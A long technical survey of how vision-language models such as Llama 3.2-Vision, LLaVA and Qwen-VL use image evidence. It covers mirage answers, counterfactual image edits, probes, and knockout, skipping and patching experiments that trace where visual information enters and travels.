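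An outsider usually has to estimate those probabilities from repeated runs. Suppose a model answers "yellow" 70% of the time and "green" 30% of the time, whatever the picture. One run on each of two photographs would give different answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, even though the image has no influence. The outsider should therefore run both photographs many times and check whether the proportions of the answers differ.

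The same paper shows why it's risky to rely on missing or blank images alone. Ahmed and colleagues put 1,000 questions to ten open models, each with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (another chest X-ray, say) and a wrong image from a different domain. An automated judge counted a mirage when the model answered as though the image supported the question. The mirage rate over all three kinds of invalid image ranged from 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88.2% for Idefics3-8B. It was 70.6% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the only cross-attention model, and 70.4% for Pixtral-12B, a projection model. The judge flagged too many answers compared with human labels, so the true rates are probably lower. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar range, 57.3% to 75.0%, for 14 models.

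Ahmed and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways. One version learned to answer questions about valid images and to decline when the image was black:

| Training | Mirages, black image | Mirages, wrong image, same domain | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Valid and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

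The version in the middle row gets a perfect result on the blank-image test: it declines every time, so its score on black images is zero and its image reliance is 1. Yet when it receives the wrong X-ray, it nearly always answers as if it had the right one. The black images did not cause this, since training on valid images alone gave 93.6%. A developer could produce such a model without intending to deceive anyone, by training it to detect failed uploads. With a closed model, an outsider can detect this only by swapping in plausible wrong images.

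### Editing one detail

Editing an image can show which part of it mattered, whereas swapping the image can't, because a swap changes everything in the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3.5-9B. The question is what a woman is pushing, and the answer is "stroller". After an edit removes the stroller, the answer changes to "none", one of the available options.

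Edits reveal the most when they contradict what is usually true. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes a familiar count, such as the number of an animal's legs. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters would have seemed able to count if tested only on the normal images, because it was right on 138 of them. It was right on only 6 of the edited images, and in 131 of the 138 pairs where it had been right on the normal image, it gave the same answer for the edited one.

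Larger models do better, but they also lean heavily on what is typical. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested eight models on 1,469 edited images, including animals with missing parts and altered fashion logos:

| Model | Right, original image | Right, edited image | Typical but wrong answer, edited image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
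| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% |

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use, since the prompts stated what is typical before asking the question. Some of the errors may also come from difficulty perceiving details in the image. When Claude Sonnet 4 received an enlarged view of the edited region, with no hint about the answer, its accuracy rose by 11.8 points. GPT-5 gained 4.5 points from a crop. Both closed models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

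Edits need to be chosen carefully to make a fair test. The instructions in *VisualFLIP* (2026) require a single definite new answer and exclude any picture in which no minimal change would produce one. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) recognises that an unchanged answer isn't always a failure, because the rest of the picture may still support it. If someone recolours a banana green but leaves a sign reading "ripe bananas", a model could reasonably go by the sign. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that editing software can also leave visible traces, and a model might react to those. A useful control is to make a similar edit to something irrelevant, such as the tablecloth, and check that the answer stays the same.

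For questions about left and right, mirroring the image avoids most of these problems. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar accuracy on original and mirrored images, so the flip doesn't make the task harder. Other edits are cheap too. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes 5,079 edits attempted with an image-editing model for a training method. Of these, 4,396 succeeded, at a total cost of about 643 yuan, or roughly 0.15 yuan per usable image.

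### From a score to a single answer

A benchmark average can't show whether the image affected any particular answer. On MMMU, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B scores 43.2 without the images and 52.0 with them. This 8.8-point gain could mean that adding the images changed 8.8% of the answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. It could also mean that 52.0% changed from wrong to right and 43.2% from right to wrong, with no question answered correctly both times. The true figures surely lie between these extremes, and finding them requires comparing the two runs question by question.

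A right answer without the image doesn't prove that the model didn't use the image when it had it. Suppose a model is asked what colour a banana is and shown a photograph of a ripe one. It might output "yellow" based on its training when the photograph is removed, but use the photograph when it is present. If the output changes to "green" when the photograph is replaced with one of an unripe banana, the model's answer to this question can depend on the image.

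These tests also do not show where in the network the model used the evidence, since the output can be the same whichever route the colour information took.

### What access do outside evaluators have?

Asadi and colleagues tested the closed models through programming interfaces on Microsoft's and Google's cloud platforms, so their method doesn't need special permission. The companies' chat apps detected a missing image more often than these interfaces did, possibly because of added safeguards, but writing "Number of attachments: 1" in the prompt brought the mirages back. An audit should therefore test the product people use, since its safeguards may differ from those of the bare model.

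Some evaluators get more access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the text a model writes before its final answer). METR was assessing misalignment risks from AI agents, not visual grounding. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release, a practice that began with GPT-4.

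An evaluator with early access could run swap and edit tests before the model is released. The developer could also permit knockouts and patches through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights. Chains of thought are of limited help, because a model can describe an absent image there too. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between such descriptions and those of real images.

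### Can internal activations reveal a mirage?

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the behaviour inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They ran each question with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the response mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled it non-mirage-like. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to predict the label from the model's internal vectors while the image was present.

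To keep the probes from merely learning which topics produce mirages, the researchers paraphrased each question four times and collected pairs in which the image was the same but the label differed. They also trained a classifier on the words of the responses alone. Random guessing would score 50% in this setting:

| Model | Benchmark | Probe on the residual stream | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
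| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes beat the word-based classifier in every comparison, so the internal vectors seem to contain information that the words don't. But the margin is sometimes tiny, and the set of pairs for Ovis on MedXpertQA had only 18 examples. Another type of probe, which used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, reached 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. That result is less impressive than it looks because the labels also come from comparing the runs with and without the image.

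Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They base this on differences between benchmarks and present it as a hypothesis, since they didn't alter any internal vectors to test it.

The labels are the main weakness. If a model answers "yellow" in similar words with and without the photograph of a ripe banana, it counts as mirage-like, even if it used the photograph to identify the colour when it had one. The probes may therefore detect questions on which the image makes no visible difference to the answer, rather than cases where the model ignored the image. Repeating the experiment with edited images would help, because a model whose answer changes to match the edit must have used the image.

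## Where does image evidence enter in cross-attention models?

Most of the evidence on cross-attention models comes from Llama 3.2-Vision, which Meta released in 11-billion- and 90-billion-parameter versions. In the smaller model, the cross-attention layers are 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38, counting from 0, according to GitCode's *Hugging Face Transformers 中的 Mllama*, a Chinese-language guide to the code. The other 32 layers come from the text-only Llama 3.1 and have no access to the image, so blocking the image in layers 4 to 7, for example, changes nothing, whatever the model has learned.

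Developers limit the number of cross-attention layers largely to save memory and computation. Alayrac and colleagues weighed memory use against performance when deciding how far apart to place these layers in the three Flamingo models. The last row of the table assumes that the larger Llama keeps the spacing of one cross-attention layer for every four others.

| Model | Self-attention layers | Cross-attention layers |
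|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-3B | 24 | 24 |
| Flamingo-9B | 40 | 10 |
| Flamingo-80B | 80 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2-Vision 11B | 32 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2-Vision 90B | 80 | 20 |

All of Llama's cross-attention layers read the same image vectors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an encoder that divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches (Raschka incorrectly gives 196). Meta's researchers observed that such encoders lose fine detail about where things are, so they combined the final output with features from five earlier encoder layers into one long vector per patch. All six sets of features therefore reach the language model together, whereas Qwen3-VL feeds features from different encoder depths into different language model layers. Unlike a projection model, which rewrites its image tokens, Llama's language model leaves the image vectors unchanged.

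### A baseline without the image

The language model in Llama 3.2-Vision stayed frozen during training, which Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes as intentional. An auditor can check that it stayed frozen by comparing the public weights of Llama 3.2-Vision and Llama 3.1, which should be identical where they overlap.

If the original language model's weights are frozen, as in Flamingo, turning off all the added layers leaves the original model. Each question can then be run with those layers on and off, which gives two sets of probabilities to compare. With invented numbers, the text model might give "yellow" 0.85 and "green" 0.05 when asked about a banana, while the full model with a photograph of an unripe one gives "green" 0.9. The difference must come from the photograph or from the layers added to read it, because everything else is the same. Swapping the photograph while leaving the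 layers on shows which.

LLaVA has no such baseline, because its developers later trained the language model with images. That training rarely included inputs without an image, so a low score when the image is withheld might partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Llama 3.1, by contrast, was built to work without images. Giving Llama 3.2 a black picture is not equivalent to withholding the image, because the picture still passes through the cross-attention layers and can change the text vectors.

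The baseline text model may respond to a question about a photograph with a message that it can't see one. Comparing the probabilities of fixed answer options avoids this problem.

Other designs can also freeze the language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains adapters of about 50 million parameters for two frozen text-only models, and describes the setup as a "controlled instrument" for studying how visual ability arises. The adapter's output appears to enter alongside the text tokens, as in a projection model. The 743-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% on MMMU with its adapter, so freezing the language model doesn't rule out good performance. Abilities that the training data didn't cover, such as comparing two images, did not appear at any size.

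### Tracing four routes

The first systematic study of information flow in Llama 3.2-Vision comes from Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Information Flow in LLaMA Vision*. They used the 11-billion-parameter model and three sets of questions: VQAv2 and Visual7W, which are about photographs, and DocVQA, which is about documents. As their published code, AImageLab's *MLLMs-FlowTracker*, shows, they kept the questions that the model answered correctly. They then changed the attention masks to block one of four routes within a window of layers:

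- from the image to the question's tokens
- from the image to the last position, which produces the answer
- from the question's tokens to the last position
- from the last position to itself

Both image routes run through the cross-attention layers, while the routes within the text use self-attention. An auditor can therefore block image input in a given window of layers without blocking the flow of information among the words. Blocking the last position's attention to itself is a mild intervention, because the residual stream still carries that position's vector forward.

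Saporita and colleagues describe four stages. The model first interprets the question. It then merges image information with the text in the early to middle layers, uses the combined vectors for task-specific reasoning, and finalizes the answer in the last layers. The architecture guarantees part of the first stage, since layers 0 to 2 come before any cross-attention and can only process text.

The spacing of the cross-attention layers also limits how precisely this method can locate where image and text merge. These layers are five apart, so a window of nine layers contains one or two of them, and a window of four may contain none. If an effect appears when the window reaches layer 13 and disappears once the window has passed it, layer 13 is clearly the entry point. But the method can't detect changes more gradual than a step from one cross-attention layer to the next.

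The model merges the image with the text later for questions about documents than for questions about photographs, after it has further processed the question's meaning. This makes sense because the query in cross-attention comes from the text, and a text position can only pick out the total on an invoice if its vector already represents that a total is wanted. A question about a banana's colour may need much less processing first. An auditor who has found where image information enters for photographs should therefore repeat the test on documents before monitoring the same layers for them.

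Keeping only correct answers can include questions that the model can answer from the wording alone, and these questions make every image route look less important than it is for the others. In longer answers, the effect also varies by word. *FG-TRACER* (2026), a follow-up, finds a consistent flow from image to text for content words, in contrast to structural words such as "of" and "the".

### The middle layers do most of the work

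Palacios and colleagues tested the 90-billion-parameter model with some of its cross-attention layers turned off. The table gives the remaining performance as a percentage of the full model's. The average covers seven benchmarks, four of them multiple-choice, two open-ended and one spatial.

| Cross-attention layers left on | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Spatial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
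| Those from 10 to 65 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| Only those outside 10 to 65 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Those from 15 to 65 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Only those outside 15 to 65 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

Without its outer cross-attention layers, the model gained on the multiple-choice tests and lost about 3% on the others. The 103.5% is an average that gives the multiple-choice tests more weight.

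If the numbers count all 100 layers and the spacing is the same as in the smaller model, the range from 10 to 65 contains 11 of the 20 cross-attention layers, and the range from 15 to 65 contains 10. So with equal numbers of layers, the middle ones preserve 99.8% of performance and the outer ones 44.6%, which suggests that the position of the layers matters more than how many there are. The 44.6% is probably a little too high because it leaves out two benchmarks.

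Even 39.5% may overstate what the outer layers contribute, because a model can answer some questions without the image. On the same seven benchmarks, the scores that Palacios and colleagues report for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, a projection model, are on average about 45% as high without images as with them. If the figure for Llama is similar, its outer cross-attention layers add almost nothing on their own.

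The low score may also come partly from disruption to the later cross-attention layers. They learned to work with text vectors that already contained image information, and with the middle layers off, they receive vectors unlike those in training. A cleaner test would leave every layer on and give the middle layers a photograph of a green banana and the outer layers one of a yellow banana. The answer would show which set of layers the model follows. This should be easy to do in Llama 3.2, because each cross-attention layer reads the image vectors directly. Du and colleagues used the same idea on models that receive image features at several depths.

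Palacios and colleagues also found that the middle layers had a larger advantage on benchmarks that depend more on the image. We would expect this if these layers supply visual information, rather than just keeping the network in a familiar state.

A layer that can admit image information may therefore have little effect on the answer. An auditor looking for the evidence behind an answer can start with the middle layers, but excluding the image still requires closing all 20 cross-attention layers, because an outer layer that makes no difference to an average score could still pass on information that decides the answer for a particular picture. A developer might also remove the outer layers permanently, which would leave fewer entry points to check. That change would first need testing on documents, because none of the seven benchmarks is specifically about them and Llama merges images with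 text later in document questions.

*ViCA* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a model whose image tokens pass through the language model's own layers. The experiment treats the text's attention to the image as cross-attention and masks it in chosen layers. Masking it in every layer reduced performance on nine benchmarks by 53.8%. Leaving it on in only eight layers (0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14) limited the loss to 6.5%, while masking it in only those eight reduced performance by 37.0%. The paper also reports that performance recovered to 99.5% with only these layers enabled, so the exact size of the smaller loss is unclear.

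The two sets of layers are also partly redundant. The eight selected layers recover 47.3 of the 53.8 points on their own, and the remaining layers recover 16.8. These add up to 64.1, more than the total to be recovered, so some of the same image information must be able to enter through either set. The remaining layers do contribute here, but they mostly supply information that the selected layers would also have supplied.

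### Gates and attention patterns are poor guides

Researchers could avoid turning anything off if they could read a layer's importance from the model's weights or attention patterns. An early candidate measure was gate size, which tended to increase with depth in Flamingo-3B. Alayrac and colleagues warned against reading gate size as importance, and left the effect of the new layers to future work. That reading would suggest that the image matters most near the end of the model. Llama 3.2-Vision 90B does not show this pattern, though it is a different model.

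Attention patterns have a different problem, which is that they may not show how much each layer matters. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, examined the cross-attention weights of the 11-billion-parameter model. A small set of image tokens attracted most of the attention, largely regardless of which text token was attending, and the pattern was similar across cross-attention layers. If the 90-billion-parameter model behaves similarly, its layers can differ greatly in how much they matter even when their attention patterns are nearly identical.

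A layer's attention weights always add up to 1 over the image tokens, so they describe how the layer divides its attention but not how much it contributes.

Lee and colleagues used the pattern to make the model cheaper to run. In the first cross-attention layer, each head selects the image tokens that receive the most attention, and the method keeps every token that at least one head selected. The later layers see only those. The researchers compared this with keeping a random half of the tokens and with keeping every other one:

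| Image tokens kept after the first cross-attention layer | SEED-Bench | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| 47% to 62%, chosen by attention | 72.1 | 47.3 | 87.3 |
| Half, every other token | 71.8 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| Half, at random | 67.0 | 44.7 | 83.2 |
| 14% to 21%, chosen by attention | 62.3 | 33.0 | 83.5 |

Roughly half of the image tokens are enough for nearly full performance. Choosing them by attention clearly beats choosing at random, but keeping every other token in a fixed pattern does almost as well on SEED-Bench and MMVP. Much of the saving therefore comes from neighbouring patches containing similar information. The larger model gave a similar result, scoring 75.4 on SEED-Bench with 51% of its tokens and 76.3 with all of them.

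The discarded half of the picture may still have had an influence. The first cross-attention layer reads all of it, and the remaining tokens may carry information from the discarded patches because the encoder has already mixed them.

### Speech models

Speech recognition systems often use cross-attention too. An encoder processes the recording, and a decoder attends to the encoder's output as it writes the transcript. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested whether the attention weights show which parts of a recording matter. They blanked out parts of the recording, measured how much the probabilities of each output token changed, and compared the resulting map with the cross-attention weights. They then repeated the test, blanking out parts of the encoder's output instead.

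By their measure, cross-attention captured about 50% of what mattered in the recording and, at best, 52% to 75% of what mattered in the encoder's output. They based the comparison on correlations, so these percentages measure how closely the maps agree, not how much of the information passed through. Agreement was better for the encoder's output because the encoder mixes information from different moments before the decoder reads it. That mixing can't explain the remaining gap, since the decoder reads the encoder's output directly. So even when the entry point is known exactly, the attention weights miss a good part of what the model uses.

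Engineers already use these weights to check grounding. *NPUsper* (2026) describes a system that runs Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on phones and uses cross-attention to validate each token before showing it. Content words normally attend to a short stretch of audio that moves forward as the transcript grows, so a word that breaks this pattern may not come from the recording. The patterns differ between decoder layers, unlike those in Llama 3.2-Vision, so the system relies on the final layer. This seems a reasonable way to catch suspicious words, but the results of Papi and colleagues suggest a word can pass the check without depending much on the audio it attends to.

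Llama 3 handles speech differently from images. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an experimental speech version in which an adapter feeds the encoded audio into the token sequence, as in a projection model. If a user supplied a photograph of a banana and a spoken description of it, turning off the cross-attention layers would block the photograph, but the model could still get the banana's colour from the recording.

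### From the entry point to the answer

Once image information has entered the text, cross-attention offers fewer routes to the answer than a projection model would, but not few enough to make tracing easy. We can count them for the 11-billion-parameter Llama and compare them with those of a projection model built on the same 32-layer language model, again ignoring any exchange among the image tokens:

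| Route from one image token to the last position | Cross-attention | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 | 32 |
| Through one particular question token | 120 | 496 |
| Through two particular question tokens, in order | 1,176 | 4,960 |

The 120 is the sum of the numbers of self-attention layers after each entry point. Information that enters a question token in layer 3 can move to the last position in any of 29 later self-attention layers, while information that enters in layer 38 can do so in only one. Cross-attention reduces the number of routes to about a quarter in every row, but the total still grows quickly with each additional stop.

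Closing all eight cross-attention layers removes all these routes. But if an answer depends on the image, the auditor may still want to know whether the colour reached the last position directly or through the word "banana". Finding out requires blocking or patching individual text positions, as in LLaVA.

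## Where does image evidence travel in projection models?

In a projection model, every position after the image can attend to it in every layer. The design therefore rules out few routes for image evidence, and experiments are needed to find which connections a trained model uses. Much of the later work builds on Zhang and colleagues, who tested four LLaVA models on six types of question about photographs, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" They kept only questions that the model answered correctly. For each layer in turn, they blocked one kind of connection in a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, is a change of −25%.

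Their main results are for the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B:

- Blocking the question's tokens from the image lowered the probability by about 60% on average in layers 0 to 4. A second drop, near layer 10, averaged 21% for four types of question and was smaller for the other two.
- Blocking the last position from the question lowered the probability by up to 30% or so, mostly in the middle layers.
- Blocking the last position from the image changed little. The one exception was a slight effect on open questions about a single object, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

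Image content seems to pass first into the question's tokens and then from there to the last position. Results were similar for the other three models.

Zhang and colleagues also blocked the patches showing the objects in the question separately from the rest of the picture. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the objects caused most of the second. They conclude that the question's tokens receive general information about the picture before information about the relevant objects. The first drop has another possible explanation, since a knockout also rescales the remaining attention weights, which could disturb the question's tokens whatever the picture shows. Letting those tokens attend to a different photograph in the same layers, instead of to none, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

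### What the prompt's own tokens hold

Even the tokens of a generic prompt gather evidence from the image, though those of a specific question might seem a more natural place for it. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, prompted InternVL2-76B, a projection model with 76 billion parameters, to "describe the image" for 80 photographs. A language model then compared the objects in the original description with those in the description after a knockout. The comparison was scored with F1, which penalises both missing and invented objects. The score reaches only about 0.8 even when the knockout has almost no effect, because the model doing the comparison matches objects imperfectly.

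When the generated words couldn't attend to the image in any layer, the score was still 0.4. All the image information in those descriptions came through the prompt's tokens, which make up less than 5% of the sequence. The descriptions still mentioned a black cat in a white sink, but they omitted the toothpaste beside it and called a marine's white cap black.

Kaduri and colleagues also kept the prompt's tokens from "describe the image", removed the image tokens, and asked yes/no questions. Guessing would score 50%:

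| Subject of the question | Full image | Prompt's tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scene | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Celebrities | 83.2% | 70.0% |
| Colour | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| Counting | 81.7% | 46.7% |

These tokens hold the gist of the picture but apparently not the colour of a banana. But they come from a request for a description, and if the request were a question about colour, its tokens might well hold the colour.

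In the reverse knockout, the prompt's tokens couldn't attend to the image but the generated words could. The score fell to zero, and the model mostly repeated "I'm sorry". One reply stated that the model had no access to an image, so the prompt's tokens may also signal that there is a picture to describe. Losing that signal could ruin the output even if the direct connections carry plenty of information, so the result doesn't establish that all visual evidence has to go through the prompt.

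### Skipping layers

Knockout stops the text from attending to the image, but the image tokens continue to exchange information with one another. Palacios and colleagues compared it with layer skipping, which blocks the same attention over a range of layers and also stops the image tokens from being processed there, by copying their vectors unchanged from the start of the range to its end. If skipping a range does more damage than knockout, the model must be processing the image in those layers in a way that the text later depends on.

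They tested six projection models and expressed performance on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with the image removed from every layer. Skipping the first six layers left more than 0.9. Performance didn't fall to chance until they had skipped about half of the network. They then skipped five layers at a time and found the most damaging position:

| Model | Most damaging window centred near | Share of depth |
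|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | layer 8 of 32 | 25% |
| InternVL2-8B | layer 12 of 32 | 38% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | layer 16 of 36 | 44% |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, skipping and knockout are harmful in the same layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, knockout has no effect in layers 6 to 12, but skipping does a lot of harm there. An auditor who used only knockout would probably dismiss these layers, even though the image tokens must be processed there before the text can use the picture.

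Training experiments also point to the middle layers. Palacios and colleagues repeated the visual training of LLaVA-1.5-7B but updated only layers 6 to 16 of the language model. This model reached 98.9% of the fully trained model's performance, compared with 93.7% when they trained the other 21 layers instead. The middle cross-attention layers also contributed most in Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, so the importance of the middle layers isn't limited to projection models.

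### A verdict that depends on one detail

With ordinary questions, there is some doubt about how much of an answer comes from the image. Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* by building 60 pairs of images that are identical outside one small region, with a median size of 2.65% of the picture. The model has to judge whether each image and the request that comes with it are safe together. In one pair, the request is "Can I cross now?" and the traffic light turns red between the two images. Both images in a pair have the same request, so any difference between the verdicts must come from the picture.

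They measured this gap in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using the pairs that each model judged correctly. When they blocked the last position from attending to any image token, at least 92% of the gap remained, even with the block in every layer at once. When they blocked the text after the image from attending to the image tokens, in a window of just one-eighth of the layers, only 24–56% remained. These verdicts therefore depend mainly on image evidence that travels through the text after the image.

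Activation patching gave similar results. Tarzjani and colleagues copied vectors from the safe run into the unsafe one and measured how much of the safe verdict this restored. Patching the edited region had its effect in early layers, and patching the text after the image had its effect in middle layers. Patching the last position restored 1–3% of the verdict before a certain layer and 91–96% from that layer on. For the image pairs, that layer was 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, 18 of 28 in InternVL3 and 26 of 48 in Gemma 3.

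In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image as safe, it correctly answered a direct question about the hazardous detail, such as "Is the traffic light red?" The image tokens encoded the hazard, but little of that information reached the text tokens after them. For the missed hazards, the text tokens' vectors moved only 9–20% as far towards "unsafe" as in correctly judged pairs. When the question was about the detail itself, they moved 75–85% as far as in those pairs.

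Strengthening this text's attention to the image tokens that pushed it most towards "unsafe" corrected 32 of 59 such failures, which is good evidence that information about the hazard was being lost at this step. A follow-up question is therefore a poor way to check whether the model used the image in an earlier answer. A correct answer to "Is the traffic light red?" shows that the model can use that part of the picture, but it may have ignored that part when it answered "Can I cross now?" earlier.

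### When does a model read a video?

In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked two projection models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, to choose between two Italian descriptions of a video. The descriptions differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path.

When the two descriptions differed in a spatial relation or a cause, removing the video lowered accuracy by 13 to 19 percentage points. Blocking only the prompt's text from the video, in all layers, lowered it by 10.6 to 15.5 points, most of that loss. Blocking the response from the video changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Within the prompt, blocking the descriptions had a much larger effect than blocking the instruction to choose between them. So these models seem to take information from the video mainly while processing the descriptions, before they start to answer.

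The effects appeared mostly in middle to late layers, but information from the video may have reached the text much earlier. Testa and colleagues blocked the connections in every layer at once and then calculated a provisional answer from each layer's vectors, so the depth at which an effect appears is the depth at which it reaches the provisional answer.

Descriptions that differed in the order of events gave less regular results. Both models scored below 50% on these even with the video, and they often favoured particular time words regardless of what the video showed, so these questions are a weak basis for conclusions about the route.

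### Some answers come straight from the image

Image evidence sometimes travels mainly from the image patches straight to the last position, rather than through the prompt. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) asked LLaVA for the colour of an animal in a photograph. For each attention head, they calculated how much the information it took from each position raised the probability of the right colour. The largest contributions came from patches showing the animal, and heads in deep layers moved this information directly to the last position. The vectors that these heads moved also encoded the right colour, whose mean reciprocal rank among all words in the vocabulary was 0.719 (1 means always first), compared with 0.017 for a random colour.

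That seems to contradict the weak direct flow that Zhang and colleagues found in the same family of models. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* offers a convincing explanation: the route depends on the task, and one route can take over when a researcher blocks the other.

The study gave Qwen3-VL-4B conflicting evidence. The image tokens came from one picture, while the vectors of the question's tokens came from a run on another picture with a different answer. If the model's answer matched the second picture, it was using image evidence carried by the question's tokens.

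| Task | Follows the text, synthetic images | Follows the text, natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position of one object in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

The model used the direct route to name an object, but when the prompt listed the possible answers, it relied much more on the text, with little change in accuracy. If colour questions work the same way, the model could use different routes to reach the same answer to "What colour is the banana?" and "Is the banana green or yellow?" Half of the question types in the LLaVA experiments listed the possible answers, which may have favoured the route through the question.

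The text tokens hold a usable copy of the image evidence, even for tasks where the model normally relies on the image tokens. Blocking the last position's access to the image in all layers never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points, even for naming objects, where the patching tests had shown that the model normally reads the image directly. In another test, the model received random noise as its image, along with question vectors from a run on the real picture, and still named 81.9% of natural objects correctly.

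The conflicting-evidence test is therefore better than knockout for finding the usual route, because both routes remain open.

### Do models read the image in early or middle layers?

In LLaVA, Zhang and colleagues found the sharpest drop in the probability of the right answer in the first few layers, yet Palacios and colleagues could skip six of these layers with little loss of performance. Both groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a difference between models can't explain this. The results may differ partly because one study measured probability and the other accuracy. A 60% drop could take the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.36, which may still be higher than that of any other word, in which case accuracy would not change.

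Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, also argue for early fusion, meaning that image and text information combine in the early layers. In seven models, they set the vectors of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Accuracy fell sharply at shallow layers and was mostly stable after layers 18 to 20. In LLaVA-1.5 and some other models, it dropped again near layer 29, which they interpret as a "review" in which the model uses the image again before answering. The Qwen models they tested showed no late drop.

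But zeroing the image tokens at layer 3 also removes the image from every later layer. If performance collapses, some necessary image information had not yet reached the text tokens, but it might not reach them until layer 12. The experiment is better at showing when the text tokens have received the necessary information, and a result of layers 18 to 20 is compatible with that information being transferred in the middle of the network.

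The late review is doubtful for a similar reason. Zeroing at layer 25 already keeps the image from layer 29, so if accuracy holds up after that, the model can hardly need to read the image again at layer 29. The drop in accuracy from zeroing at layer 29 may come from the zeros themselves, which are unlike the values the model normally processes. Song and colleagues also report that LLaVA's attention pattern changes at layer 29, but this doesn't show that the answer depends on the change.

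*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) gives a direct reason to distrust results from zeroing image tokens. In tests on four other models, zeroing the tokens once lowered accuracy by up to 35 points more than zeroing them again after every layer. Repeated zeroing removes at least as much image information, so the extra loss must come from how the later layers process the zeros.

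The same paper avoids this problem by swapping in the image tokens of a similar photograph with the opposite answer. The model processes photograph A up to a chosen layer. The researchers then replace its image tokens with those from photograph B at the same layer, leave the text as it is, and let the model finish. Whatever influence of A remains must already have entered the text. They repeat this in the other direction and average the two effects:

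*C*ₖ = ½ [(*m*(text A, image B) − *m*(B)) + (*m*(A) − *m*(text B, image A))]

Here *m* is the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and *k* is the layer of the swap. Suppose, as an invented example, that the question is "Is the banana green?" and *m* is +4 for a green banana and −4 for a yellow one, a total difference of 8. After a swap at layer 10, *m* is +1 in the run with the green banana's text and −2 in the run with the yellow banana's text. Then *C*₁₀ = ½ (5 + 6) = 5.5, so 69% of the image's effect has entered the text by layer 10. If *C*₉ was 3.5, layer 10 contributed 2, or 25% of the total. The contributions of all layers add up to 100%, which isn't true of separate knockouts.

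In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 8, 10 and 11 together contribute 72%. These layers closely match the most damaging window in the skipping experiment and the second drop in the LLaVA knockouts. The first drop doesn't clearly match any of the largest contributors, so it may reflect general processing of the prompt, or disruption, more than the evidence that decides between two answers.

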